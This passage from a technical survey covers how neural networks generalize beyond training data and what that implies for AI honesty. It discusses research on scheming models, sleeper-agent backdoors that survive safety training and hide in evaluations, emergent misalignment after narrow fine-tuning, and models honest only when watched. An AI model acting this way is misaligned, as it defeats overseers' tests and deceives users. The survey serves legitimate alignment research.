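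Designers can sometimes avoid the limitation by building the nonlinear step into the network. For example, the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeatedly adding the length of a road to a known distance and taking the minimum over all the roads that lead to a place. A network with a built-in minimum only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and it extrapolated well, while a network that summed over the roads did not. But the designer has to know how to solve the problem before training.

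A small change to the architecture can also change how a network behaves far from its training data. Layer normalization rescales the activations in a layer to a standard size, and Transformers normally use some form of it. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the data. For a broad class of networks without one, they construct training data that make the expected output grow without limit. In their experiments, the predictions of networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with it soon leveled off.

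A bounded output can still be wrong, and the bound may be very loose because it contains a factor equal to the number of training examples. It also applies to the average over random starting weights, not to each network. However, the leveling off fits a broader observation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training distribution. This constant tends to be close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

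Ziomek and colleagues also show that the bound depends on how training selects the weights. Some weights that minimize the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs outside the training data, even in a network with layer normalization, so a low loss and a known architecture are not enough to guarantee the bound.

### The lowest-degree function that fits

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies functions of bits, each +1 or −1, when some combinations of bit values never occur in training. Any such function can be written as a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three bits is $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$. Its degree is 3, the number of bits in the largest product.

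The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the least weight on products of many bits. Of two functions that fit the data, the one with the smaller sum of squared coefficients on the products of the highest degree ranks first. If the sums are equal, the same comparison is made one degree lower, and so on. There is always exactly one function that ranks above all the others.

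Suppose the correct rule is the product $x_0x_1$ and the two bits are never both −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then $x_0 + x_1 - 1$.

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Correct rule: $x_0x_1$ | Interpolator: $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | no |

Abbe and colleagues prove that a trained random features model approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as its single hidden layer becomes infinitely wide and the number of input bits, $d$, grows. The hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The result holds when the correct rule depends on a small number of the $d$ bits.

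As in the linear example with $b = 0$, the proof starts from the fact that gradient descent starting at zero finds the solution with the smallest output weights. The squared strength of a product of $k$ bits in a typical hidden unit is about $d^{-k}$, so reproducing that product requires output weights with a total squared size of order $d^k$. With $d = 100$ input bits, that total is about 100 for a single bit and about 10,000 for a product of two. The solution with the smallest weights is therefore the one with the lowest degree. If the hidden units square their inputs, however, single bits and pairs are about equally strong, and the preference for single bits disappears.

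### A feature that is fixed in training

In the problem of the cat and dog photos, the minimum-degree rule selects the intended classifier. Let $x_1$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $x_2$ be +1 for a red pixel and −1 for a yellow one. The intended classifier is then $x_1$, which has degree 1, and the XOR rival is $x_1x_2$, which has degree 2.

More generally, the minimum-degree interpolator never uses a bit that was constant in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof. If a function that fits the training data uses such a bit, replacing the bit with its constant value gives a new function that still fits all the data and has less weight on high degrees, so the original wasn't the minimum.

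This would be good news about deceptive alignment if it applied to language models, because the rule would discard the cue that a deceptive model relies on.

But the rule also discards the cue if the right answer depends on it. For example, if a backup system was always running while an agent trained, then under this rule the agent would act in deployment as if the backup were still running. Abbe and colleagues calculate the resulting error for certain linear networks with small starting weights. If the correct function has a coefficient $c$ on the fixed bit, the network adds $c$ to its constant term instead. When the bit flips, the output is off by $2c$, which gives a squared error of $4c^2$.

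When two features always agree in training, the rule averages them instead of choosing one. In a simplified CoinRun, let $x_c$ be the side of the coin and $x_e$ the side of the end of the level, with $x_c = x_e$ in every training level. Both features have degree 1, and the minimum-degree interpolator is their average, $(x_c + x_e)/2$, because two coefficients of one half have a smaller sum of squares than a single coefficient of 1. When the coin and the end are on opposite sides, the interpolator outputs 0, which favors neither side. The real agent usually ran to the end, so this rule does not describe a network that learns from images of a game.

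An assistant's training may be closer to this second case. If the scorer approved of every honest answer in training, honesty and approval were features that always agreed, and the minimum-degree rule would not favor honesty.

### Do Transformers follow the rule?

Abbe and colleagues trained small Transformers on three functions of 15 bits, and the learned functions were very close to the minimum-degree interpolators. Every position in these Transformers could attend to every other position, whereas language models usually have causal attention, where a position cannot attend to later ones.

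With causal attention and no explicit position information, what the models learned depended on where the relevant bits were. They were trained on the product of two bits, $x_0x_1$, with $x_0$ fixed at +1. In six of eight arrangements, the coefficient of the product was at most 0.15, so the model had mostly learned the single varying bit, $x_1$. In one arrangement the coefficient was 0.55, and the learned function was $0.45x_1 + 0.55x_0x_1$. If $x_0$ flips to −1, the output is $-0.1x_1$, so the model barely favors either answer. Adding position information reduced the largest coefficient of the product to 0.17.

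*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives another exception, in which the rule makes wrong predictions for Transformers. Abbe and colleagues think such failures mostly occur when nearly all the input bits are relevant. They also found that large learning rates can weaken the preference for low degree in some other kinds of network.

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the preference by giving a Transformer an attention mask designed for each task. The mask influences which positions the model combines. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

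| Task | Seen inputs, standard | Unseen inputs, standard | Unseen inputs, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three bits | 100% | 60.1% | 100% |
| Sum of products of three neighboring bits | 93.6% | 4.1% | 99.2% |

The minimum-degree rule predicts the 0% in the first row, since −3 has the wrong sign. The mask reversed this result without new training data. When Ma and colleagues put the same pattern into the starting weights instead, training largely erased it, and accuracy on the product of two bits stayed at 0%. So the selection rule depends on details of the architecture, and the researchers could correct it only because they knew the right answer for the unseen inputs.

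The theory for Transformers is less complete. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proves a generalization result for low-degree functions, but for an idealized learner that prefers solutions on which small changes in the weights have little effect. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that Transformers with random weights favor functions whose output rarely changes when one bit flips. Transformers learned to report the first bit of a string at the lengths the paper tested, although this result suggests they should be practically unable to learn it for long strings. A proof about random weights can therefore be a poor guide to trained ones.

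### Rules that extend to longer inputs

The theory with the best record on trained Transformers concerns length generalization, the ability to perform a task correctly on inputs longer than those in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) analyzes an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs up to length $n/2$. It then chooses a Transformer that reproduces them exactly and has nearly the lowest possible complexity. The complexity measure includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends only on position.

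Suppose that one algorithm solves the task at every length and meets certain conditions, mainly that it uses positions only in simple ways, such as looking at the previous symbol or at every third symbol. The theorem shows that when $n$ is larger than some length $N_0$, the Transformer the learner chooses after training on inputs up to length $n/2$ is correct on inputs up to length $n$.

The proof works by elimination. Because the complexity stays bounded, the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on inputs of some finite length, and the learner drops it when the training inputs reach that length. Once the learner has dropped all the wrong algorithms, any that remain are correct at all lengths.

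The researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to determine which tasks have a suitable algorithm. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals, but no C-RASP program can check whether the number of a's is even. The suitable algorithms also cannot copy arbitrary strings or add arbitrarily long numbers. They can carry only about $C\log N$ bits of information from the first $N$ symbols to the next $N$, for some constant $C$, while copying $N$ random bits requires carrying all $N$.

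Huang and colleagues then trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tests included 17 regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. The Transformers handled the longer inputs for the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory. For example, the models could copy long strings with no repeated symbols but had difficulty when symbols were repeated.

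The match is impressive, but the researchers chose training settings such as model size based on performance on lengths up to 100, so results on longer inputs influenced the choice of model. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to every short input, whereas real training uses only a sample of them and may not find the least complex solution.

More recent results fill some of these gaps. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli et al., 2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. The procedure gives different answers for strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalize to longer strings much better on one of these patterns than on the other, and earlier theories could not explain why. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning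 with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) analyzes gradient descent instead of an idealized learner, but only on synthetic tasks that involve tracking a changing state.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length $N_0$ from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two layers. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length. That would solve a problem about integer equations that mathematicians have proved no algorithm can solve.

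More restricted programs have computable limits on the training length they require. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves such limits for one-layer programs and certain two-layer programs. For Transformers with fixed numerical precision, Yang, Bergsträßer and their coauthors show that the required length can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Ignoring constants, a program of size 50 could require a training string of $2^{50}$ symbols, about $10^{15}$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial limit by measuring strings in a compressed form that abbreviates repetition.

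### Testing the theory on pretrained models

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these predictions hold for language models already trained on large amounts of text. The experiments asked versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with up to 70 billion weights, to copy strings or to find the symbol to the left or right of a given symbol.

The pretrained models were consistently better at finding the symbol on the right than the one on the left, although the two should be equally easy according to the theory. This is presumably because predicting text requires finding the symbol on the right more often. The models also did badly at finding the neighbor of the first occurrence of a repeated symbol, a task the theory classifies as learnable. They copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly at lengths up to 50, although the theory gives no guarantee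 for this task.

The theory predicted behavior better on longer text and after further training. When the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless text, their errors began mainly after tokens with more than one possible successor, where the theory predicts difficulty. Fine-tuning on the specific task removed the difference between left and right wherever the theory guarantees length generalization. Pretraining therefore changed which abilities the models showed in ways that a theory of models trained from scratch did not predict, but it did not remove the underlying limits.

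### What is missing for honesty

Theorists can make these predictions because they know which functions the model could compute, which of those functions training selects, and how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

| Setting | Possible functions | Selection rule | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight example | Weighted sums | Keep the starting weight in unseen directions | Inputs with a nonzero second coordinate |
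| Xu and colleagues | Wide two-layer ReLU networks | Gradient descent with a known kernel | Points farther from the origin |
| Abbe and colleagues | Functions of bits | Lowest degree | Listed combinations of bits |
| Huang and colleagues | Transformers | Lowest complexity | Longer strings |

For a language model's honesty, developers have only the first, and only in a formal sense. The architecture determines which functions the model can compute, but nobody can say which settings of the weights make it honest.

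Many functions can fit the same training data, and there is no known rule for which one a language model will learn. Researchers can derive such a rule for a single training process on a simple task, but language models are trained in several stages, each starting from the weights the last one produced. A general preference for simple functions might provide an approximate rule, but "simple" would need a definition that applies to these models.

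A precise description of the shift is missing too. Anyone can check whether an input is longer than 50 symbols, but a model would infer that nobody is watching from many details of its input. Even a developer who somehow knew that a model followed the minimum-degree rule would need this description to predict its behavior. If being watched is a single feature that never varied in training, the rule predicts that the model will ignore it. If honesty and approval always went together in training but no longer do when nobody is watching, the rule predicts a compromise between them.

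## Can simplicity explain which solution training selects?

The missing selection rule for neural networks may be roughly a preference for simple functions. If so, whether training produces an honest assistant or one that is honest only when watched depends on which is simpler, in whatever sense of "simple" applies to a network's weights.

### Why random weights favor simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis gave this idea its best-known support in 2019. They studied small networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are $2^{128}$ functions of this kind, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. When the researchers drew weights at random, some functions appeared many times, although repeats would almost never occur if every function were equally likely. The functions that recurred were simple in the sense that a list of their 128 outputs compresses well.

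A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) sketches a short argument that explains part of this. If random weights produce a function with probability $2^{-20}$, an efficient code can describe it in about 20 bits to anyone who knows the architecture, because efficient codes give more probable functions shorter descriptions. A function that takes at least 100 bits to describe therefore can't have a probability much above $2^{-100}$, apart from a constant factor that depends on the architecture.

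This limits only how common complex functions can be, so simple functions may be rare too. The argument also applies to any learning machine with a short description, including one that fits polynomials, so it doesn't explain why neural networks generalize better than most other learning machines.

The strength of the preference for simplicity also matters, because roughly $2^K$ functions take $K$ bits to describe. If each had a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the preference would just cancel the growth in their number. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* found a preference of about this strength. Networks whose random weights had a wider spread had a weaker preference and generalized much worse when the correct function was simple.

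Training doesn't draw weights at random. In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared how often stochastic gradient descent found a particular function with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two frequencies were strongly correlated in their image and text experiments.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's weight space. They also cite experiments in which random search found networks that generalized well. They leave open whether this preference for simpler functions extends to all short programs, and what it implies for the algorithms developers actually use.

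The evidence is less clear for large language models. In the OLMo3 and Apertus checkpoints, measures meant to capture complexity predicted generalization barely better than random numbers did.

### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the preference for simplicity precise. It applies to models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same function. It treats training as Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior distribution $\varphi$ over weights and raises the probability of settings that predict the data well.

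Let $\hat L(w)$ be the average loss of the weights $w$ on $n$ examples, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The posterior weight of a region $U$ is then

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\hat L(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Dividing this by the same integral over all weights gives the probability that the learner ends up in $U$. The free energy of the region is $-\ln Z_n(U)$, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Under certain technical conditions, and for large $n$,

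$$-\ln Z_n(U) \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the sample loss of the best weights in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient.

Both terms come from approximating the integral. Weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of the best contribute nearly as much to the integral as the best weights, and much worse weights contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume of the nearly best weights. Hoogland (2025) explains in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that the volume of weights within ε of the best loss scales like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Setting ε to $1/n$ gives a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the formula.

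For one weight with loss $w^2$, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the exponent λ is 1/2. For two weights with loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, they form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, λ is 1/2 again. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that training has to determine fewer weights, or determine them less precisely.

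### Two competing solutions

Suppose one solution is simpler, with a λ lower by 50, and the other is more accurate, with a loss lower by 0.0001. The simpler solution's extra loss adds $0.0001n$ to its free energy, and the more accurate solution's extra complexity adds $50\ln n$ to its free energy.

| Examples ($n$) | Cost of extra loss | Cost of extra complexity | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
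| 10,000 | 1 | 461 | $10^{200}$ to 1 for the simpler |
| 1 million | 100 | 691 | $10^{257}$ to 1 for the simpler |
| 7.94 million | 794 | 794 | even |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 806 | $10^{84}$ to 1 for the accurate |

If we ignore smaller terms in the free energy, the simpler solution is more probable as long as $n/\ln n$ is below $50/0.0001 = 500{,}000$, which holds until $n$ reaches about 8 million. The switch is abrupt, since about 150,000 more examples, 2% of the total, are enough to change the odds from 1,000 to 1 for the simpler solution to 1,000 to 1 against it.

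Eight million examples is very few for a language model. But the average difference in loss can be much smaller if the accurate solution does better only in rare situations. If its loss is one unit lower on just one example in a billion, and the difference in λ is the same, the simpler solution stays ahead until about 1.4 trillion examples.

If both solutions give the same outputs on every input that can occur in training, their losses are equal, and the odds in favor of the simpler one after $n$ examples are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in λ. Even a difference of 1/2, equivalent to one more weight that must be set precisely, gives odds of 1,000 to 1 after a million examples. A small difference in complexity can therefore decide which function a Bayesian learner selects, even though the twenty bits for a trigger hardly changed the generalization bound.

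### When the simpler solution is misaligned

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a preference for simple solutions could be a basic obstacle to alignment. Even if developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and the training data built from them have a unique best solution that is perfectly aligned, a shortcut that complies with the specification on most inputs may need far fewer effective weights. With a finite amount of data, training could then select the simple misaligned solution over the complex aligned one, even though the data contain no mistakes. Pruning or rounding the weights to make a model cheaper to run could worsen the problem, because it gives up some accuracy for lower complexity.

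They present this as a proof of concept and don't show that it has happened to any deployed model. The closest experiment they cite is by Carroll and colleagues, who trained Transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. During training, the networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, as the formula would suggest if training steps played the role of examples. But the simpler, lower-λ solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized the training tasks. More training made the networks more accurate on the training tasks by moving them away from the general solution.

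Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment needs a theory of generalization, even if the rest of machine learning has largely managed without one. They note that engineers built early steam engines by trial and error too, but that accidents at higher pressures and temperatures made a deeper theory necessary for safety.

Hoogland's account of this history also gives the other side some support. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in 1817, a British parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. These practical precautions came decades before thermodynamics.

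The other view is that the relation between data, internal structure and behavior is too complicated to understand, so researchers should work on guardrails and policy instead. In response, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to the interpretable features that researchers have found inside large language models, but they concede that it may still not be possible to understand models as well as safety requires.

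### Is gradient descent close enough to Bayes?

Gradient descent follows a single path from a particular starting point, whereas the free energy formula describes a distribution over all weights. Hoogland acknowledges this gap. He derives predictions for the Bayesian learner and then checks whether they hold for real networks.

The 2021 comparison by Mingard and colleagues suggests that the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling is often small, and Skalse, one of its coauthors, doesn't consider it a significant problem for the theory. But a commenter on his post notes that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the answers even though a general solution exists, and argues that nobody can explain this without distinguishing the two methods.

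The BERT experiments are also evidence against a close match between training and sampling from a posterior. If every run had sampled from the same posterior, a free energy difference of even 20 between two solutions would have led practically all the runs to the same one. Instead, some runs always applied a shortcut and others mostly avoided it. Fine-tuning is brief, so each run may have settled into whichever solution it could reach easily.

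The formula is also exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the formula's error could be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of weights. Daniel Murfet, a leading proponent of the theory, replied to a similar worry from Skalse that this is an empirical question. He and his colleagues had found that the formula worked surprisingly well with little data, but he considered it an open question whether it would work for models as large as language models.

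### What λ leaves out

Even if gradient descent followed the formula exactly, the formula contains only the loss and λ. Between solutions with equal loss, it would favor the simpler one, whether or not that one was aligned. An assistant that is always honest may well be simpler than one that is honest except when a trigger appears, because the second also needs a way to detect the trigger. But an assistant that says whatever the scorer will approve of might be simpler than either. Nobody knows how these solutions compare in λ for a large model.

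Another problem is that λ depends only on the training loss, so a single region with a low λ can contain functions that behave differently on other inputs. In the earlier example with two weights, the second weight had no effect on the training loss but changed the prediction for a new input. λ is 1/2 at every value of that weight, so the free energy formula gives the same result for all of them, and a Bayesian learner's belief about the weight doesn't change from its prior.

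### Skalse's objection

Skalse argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain generalization, because nothing in it guarantees that a low λ corresponds to a simple function. His example is a model that learns polynomials:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

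Given the single data point $(1, 1)$, most people would guess the constant function $f(x) = 1$. Skalse says that $x^4$ has the lowest λ, because many of the weights near that solution can change without changing the function. The model would then be biased toward a complicated function, even though the model meets the theory's assumptions.

The example doesn't quite work as he describes it. With data only at $x = 1$, λ is 1/2 for both functions. With enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 whichever function generated the data, because every coefficient adds 1/2. Only a smaller term of the free energy differs between the two, and that term does favor $x^4$.

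A model with two weights, $f(x) = ax^4 + b^3$, illustrates his point better. If the data come from $x^4$, then $b$ must be near zero, where errors in $b$ raise the loss only in proportion to $b^6$. This adds 1/6 to λ, for a total of 2/3. If the data come from the constant function 1, then $b$ must be near 1, where small errors raise the loss more, and λ is 1, so $x^4$ is the simpler function by this measure.

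Murfet agreed that models of this kind exist, but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of the weights in a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity in the abstract. He then separated two questions that people often conflate. He thinks the theory comes close to answering how models with more weights than data can generalize at all, but he agreed that it is far from answering why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data.

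Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam defended the theory more strongly. Skalse had complained that it ignores the map from weights to functions, but λ depends on that map as well as on the prior and the data. The theory also includes a generalization result: with $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new examples approaches $\lambda/n$, which is about 0.001 when λ is 1,000 and $n$ is a million. This improves on estimates that only count the weights, but the new examples must still come from the training distribution.

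Other replies tried to show that λ does track simplicity in neural networks. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is learning it, the fourth unit is spare. If that unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output, which lowers λ. A network that needs all four units has less of this freedom. Skalse accepts that a low λ probably does go with simple functions in neural networks. But he argues that this is an extra fact about neural networks that must be established separately, and that anyone who has established it no longer needs the rest of the theory to explain generalization.

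Skalse's criticism of the theory's explanation of generalization is largely right, and Murfet conceded most of it. The theory's account of when a learner should switch from one solution to another is better supported, and Skalse expects it to help us understand sudden changes during training.

### Universal induction

One can also define a solution's simplicity without reference to any particular network, as the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, in which a program of $K$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-K}$. No computer can carry it out exactly, because that would require determining which programs eventually stop, so it serves as an ideal for comparison.

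Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any explanation of generalization needs something like a preference for simplicity, because data alone never favor one prediction over another. In one of their examples, a function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and is known to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ functions fit, and exactly one in 19 of them sends 0 to 0, the same share as for every other possible value. Most people would guess that $f(x) = x$, but the cubic $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with remainders taken after division by 19, fits equally well and sends 0 to 9.

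Past experience with similar problems doesn't settle the matter, because applying it to the next problem is also a prediction. This applies to evolution too. If the first organisms had computed functions drawn uniformly from all possible functions, those that survived three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

Simplicity depends on the programming language, which raises the same difficulty as "grue". Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest names to the most probable items. The usual answer is that changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant is the length of a translator, which can easily exceed the 20 bits that a trigger might add.

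Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to an "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner can already look up. Someone with internet access, for example, can produce the whole text of *Hamlet* with a short command. They prove that a Solomonoff learner with such access has a total loss at most slightly higher than any rival's, unless the rival's program contains extra information about the data. The gap can then be larger, but only to the extent of that extra information.

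They acknowledge that this doesn't mean the learner's predictions will be right. They also apply Goodman's "grue" problem to AI safety, replacing the date with any condition $E$ that holds throughout training and fails in deployment. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the same training could equally well teach a model to give safe responses or saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks work by introducing such a condition.

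If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, a Solomonoff learner gives "safe" about a million times the weight of "saferous", and no amount of training data changes that ratio. This is reassuring if the language has a short word for "safe" and the learner's other candidates are no shorter. But the theorem doesn't rule out the opposite result. If the true continuation is the saferous one, the learner is confidently wrong at the first step of deployment, and its loss of about 20 bits is within what the theorem allows. Like the regret bounds of online learning, the guarantee can't exclude a single bad act.

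### Do these arguments make scheming likely?

A scheming model behaves well in training to get power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether ordinary training would produce one, and part of the case for expecting it is a counting argument. A model needs fairly specific goals to get high reward without scheming, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since pretending to be aligned would help with most of them. So there seem to be many more ways for training to produce a schemer than a model that is aligned or merely wants reward.

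A related argument is that if almost any goal can lead a model to scheme, training can use the simplest one, whereas the goal that developers intend may take a long description. Carlsmith also considers a reason training might select against schemers. A schemer has to work out that it is in training and what behavior will serve its goal, which takes extra computation that training might remove. He gives scheming a probability of about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models that are advanced enough to scheme. He treats the many ways a model could come to scheme only as a reason to take scheming seriously, and doesn't rely on a strict count of them.

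Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new examples than fit both, just as 18 out of 19 functions in the whole-number example don't send 0 to 0. Since networks do generalize, they conclude that it must be a mistake to count possibilities and treat them as equally likely. They also deny that a network has a separate place for a goal that training could fill with whichever goal is simplest. On their view, "goal" is a loose description of many learned patterns of behavior. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

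Their first point defeats any argument that counts functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that a sound counting argument would count programs or weight settings instead. Simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalize. To establish that it also predicts scheming, someone would have to show that schemers occupy more of the weight space than honest models do.

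Suppose there are a billion training examples, every candidate has the same loss, and each kind of schemer has a λ higher by 1 than the honest model's. The free energy formula then gives each kind a billionth of the honest model's weight, so it would take a billion different kinds to match the honest model. If a schemer's λ were instead lower by 1, a single kind would have a billion times the honest model's weight. The number of possible goals therefore matters much less than which solution is simpler, and neither side has measured which one is.

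Researchers could start by training one model with a planted trigger and another without it, then comparing their estimated λ. But a planted trigger may take up much more or much less of the weight space than one that developed by itself.

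## What happens to a behavior when the model is trained further?

The finite-class bound holds for every function in the class, so it still covers a model after further training, but the limit then depends on the updated model's loss on the old sample. In the earlier example, a sample loss of 0.03 and a gap of 0.059 limited the expected loss to 0.089. If fine-tuning on new data raises the sample loss to 0.20, the limit rises to 0.259. The theorem cannot predict this increase before the update.

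Running the updated model on the old sample would restore the guarantee, but it would not support Statement B, which is made before the update. To support that statement, developers would need to know how training on some examples changes behavior on other inputs.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) explains that models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field can misbehave in unrelated contexts. For instance, a model that learned to give dangerous advice about electrical wiring might become hostile in conversations about history, which a test on new wiring questions would not reveal.

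*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model but not choose an earlier checkpoint. For these models, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

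These results are encouraging, but the effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between severity and model size. Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the trend is concerning because companies tend to deploy large models.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers normalized the data while preserving its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers suggest that some of the reported misalignment may be an artifact of the datasets and evaluations. This still shouldn't reassure developers much, because an effect that depends on minor properties of the data is hard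 to predict.

Repairs can also be incomplete. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that three mitigations used in production reduced misalignment but made what remained depend on triggers, some of them entirely benign prompts. The paper also reports that, in an appendix to the study of 12 models, early stopping removed the effect in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. A repaired model could therefore pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a trigger appears.

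### A backdoor that survived safety training

Further training sometimes changes a behavior too little. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. The trigger can look harmless; *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt.

According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior could survive the researchers' attempts to remove it with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better. These models then seemed safe in evaluations but still had the backdoor.

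A backdoor might survive safety training if its trigger never appears in the training data, because removing the backdoor wouldn't lower the loss. Its survival isn't guaranteed, though, because an update can change a model's behavior on inputs that the new data don't contain.

Later results were mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to install the backdoor, and whether the installation included training on written-out reasoning. Training on such reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, contrary to the original finding.

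The replication used Llama models that had already had safety training, while the original study used a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The replicators don't claim that the original result was wrong, but they predict that what they call "pirate training" (presumably, teaching the model to talk like a pirate) would have removed the original backdoor.

A conditional behavior can survive safety training, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Its survival depends partly on how it was trained into the model. Similarly, models with equal loss can differ in how easily they learn from fine-tuning.

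### How one example changes the answer to another

The most direct theory of further training calculates what a single step does. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the result for classifiers, but it is simplest for a model $f$ with one number as its output. Suppose developers take a gradient step of size $\eta$ on an example $u$. The step changes the weights by $-\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(u)$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output and $\nabla f(u)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a small step, the output on another input $o$ then changes by

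$$\Delta f(o) \approx -\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(o)\cdot\nabla f(u).$$

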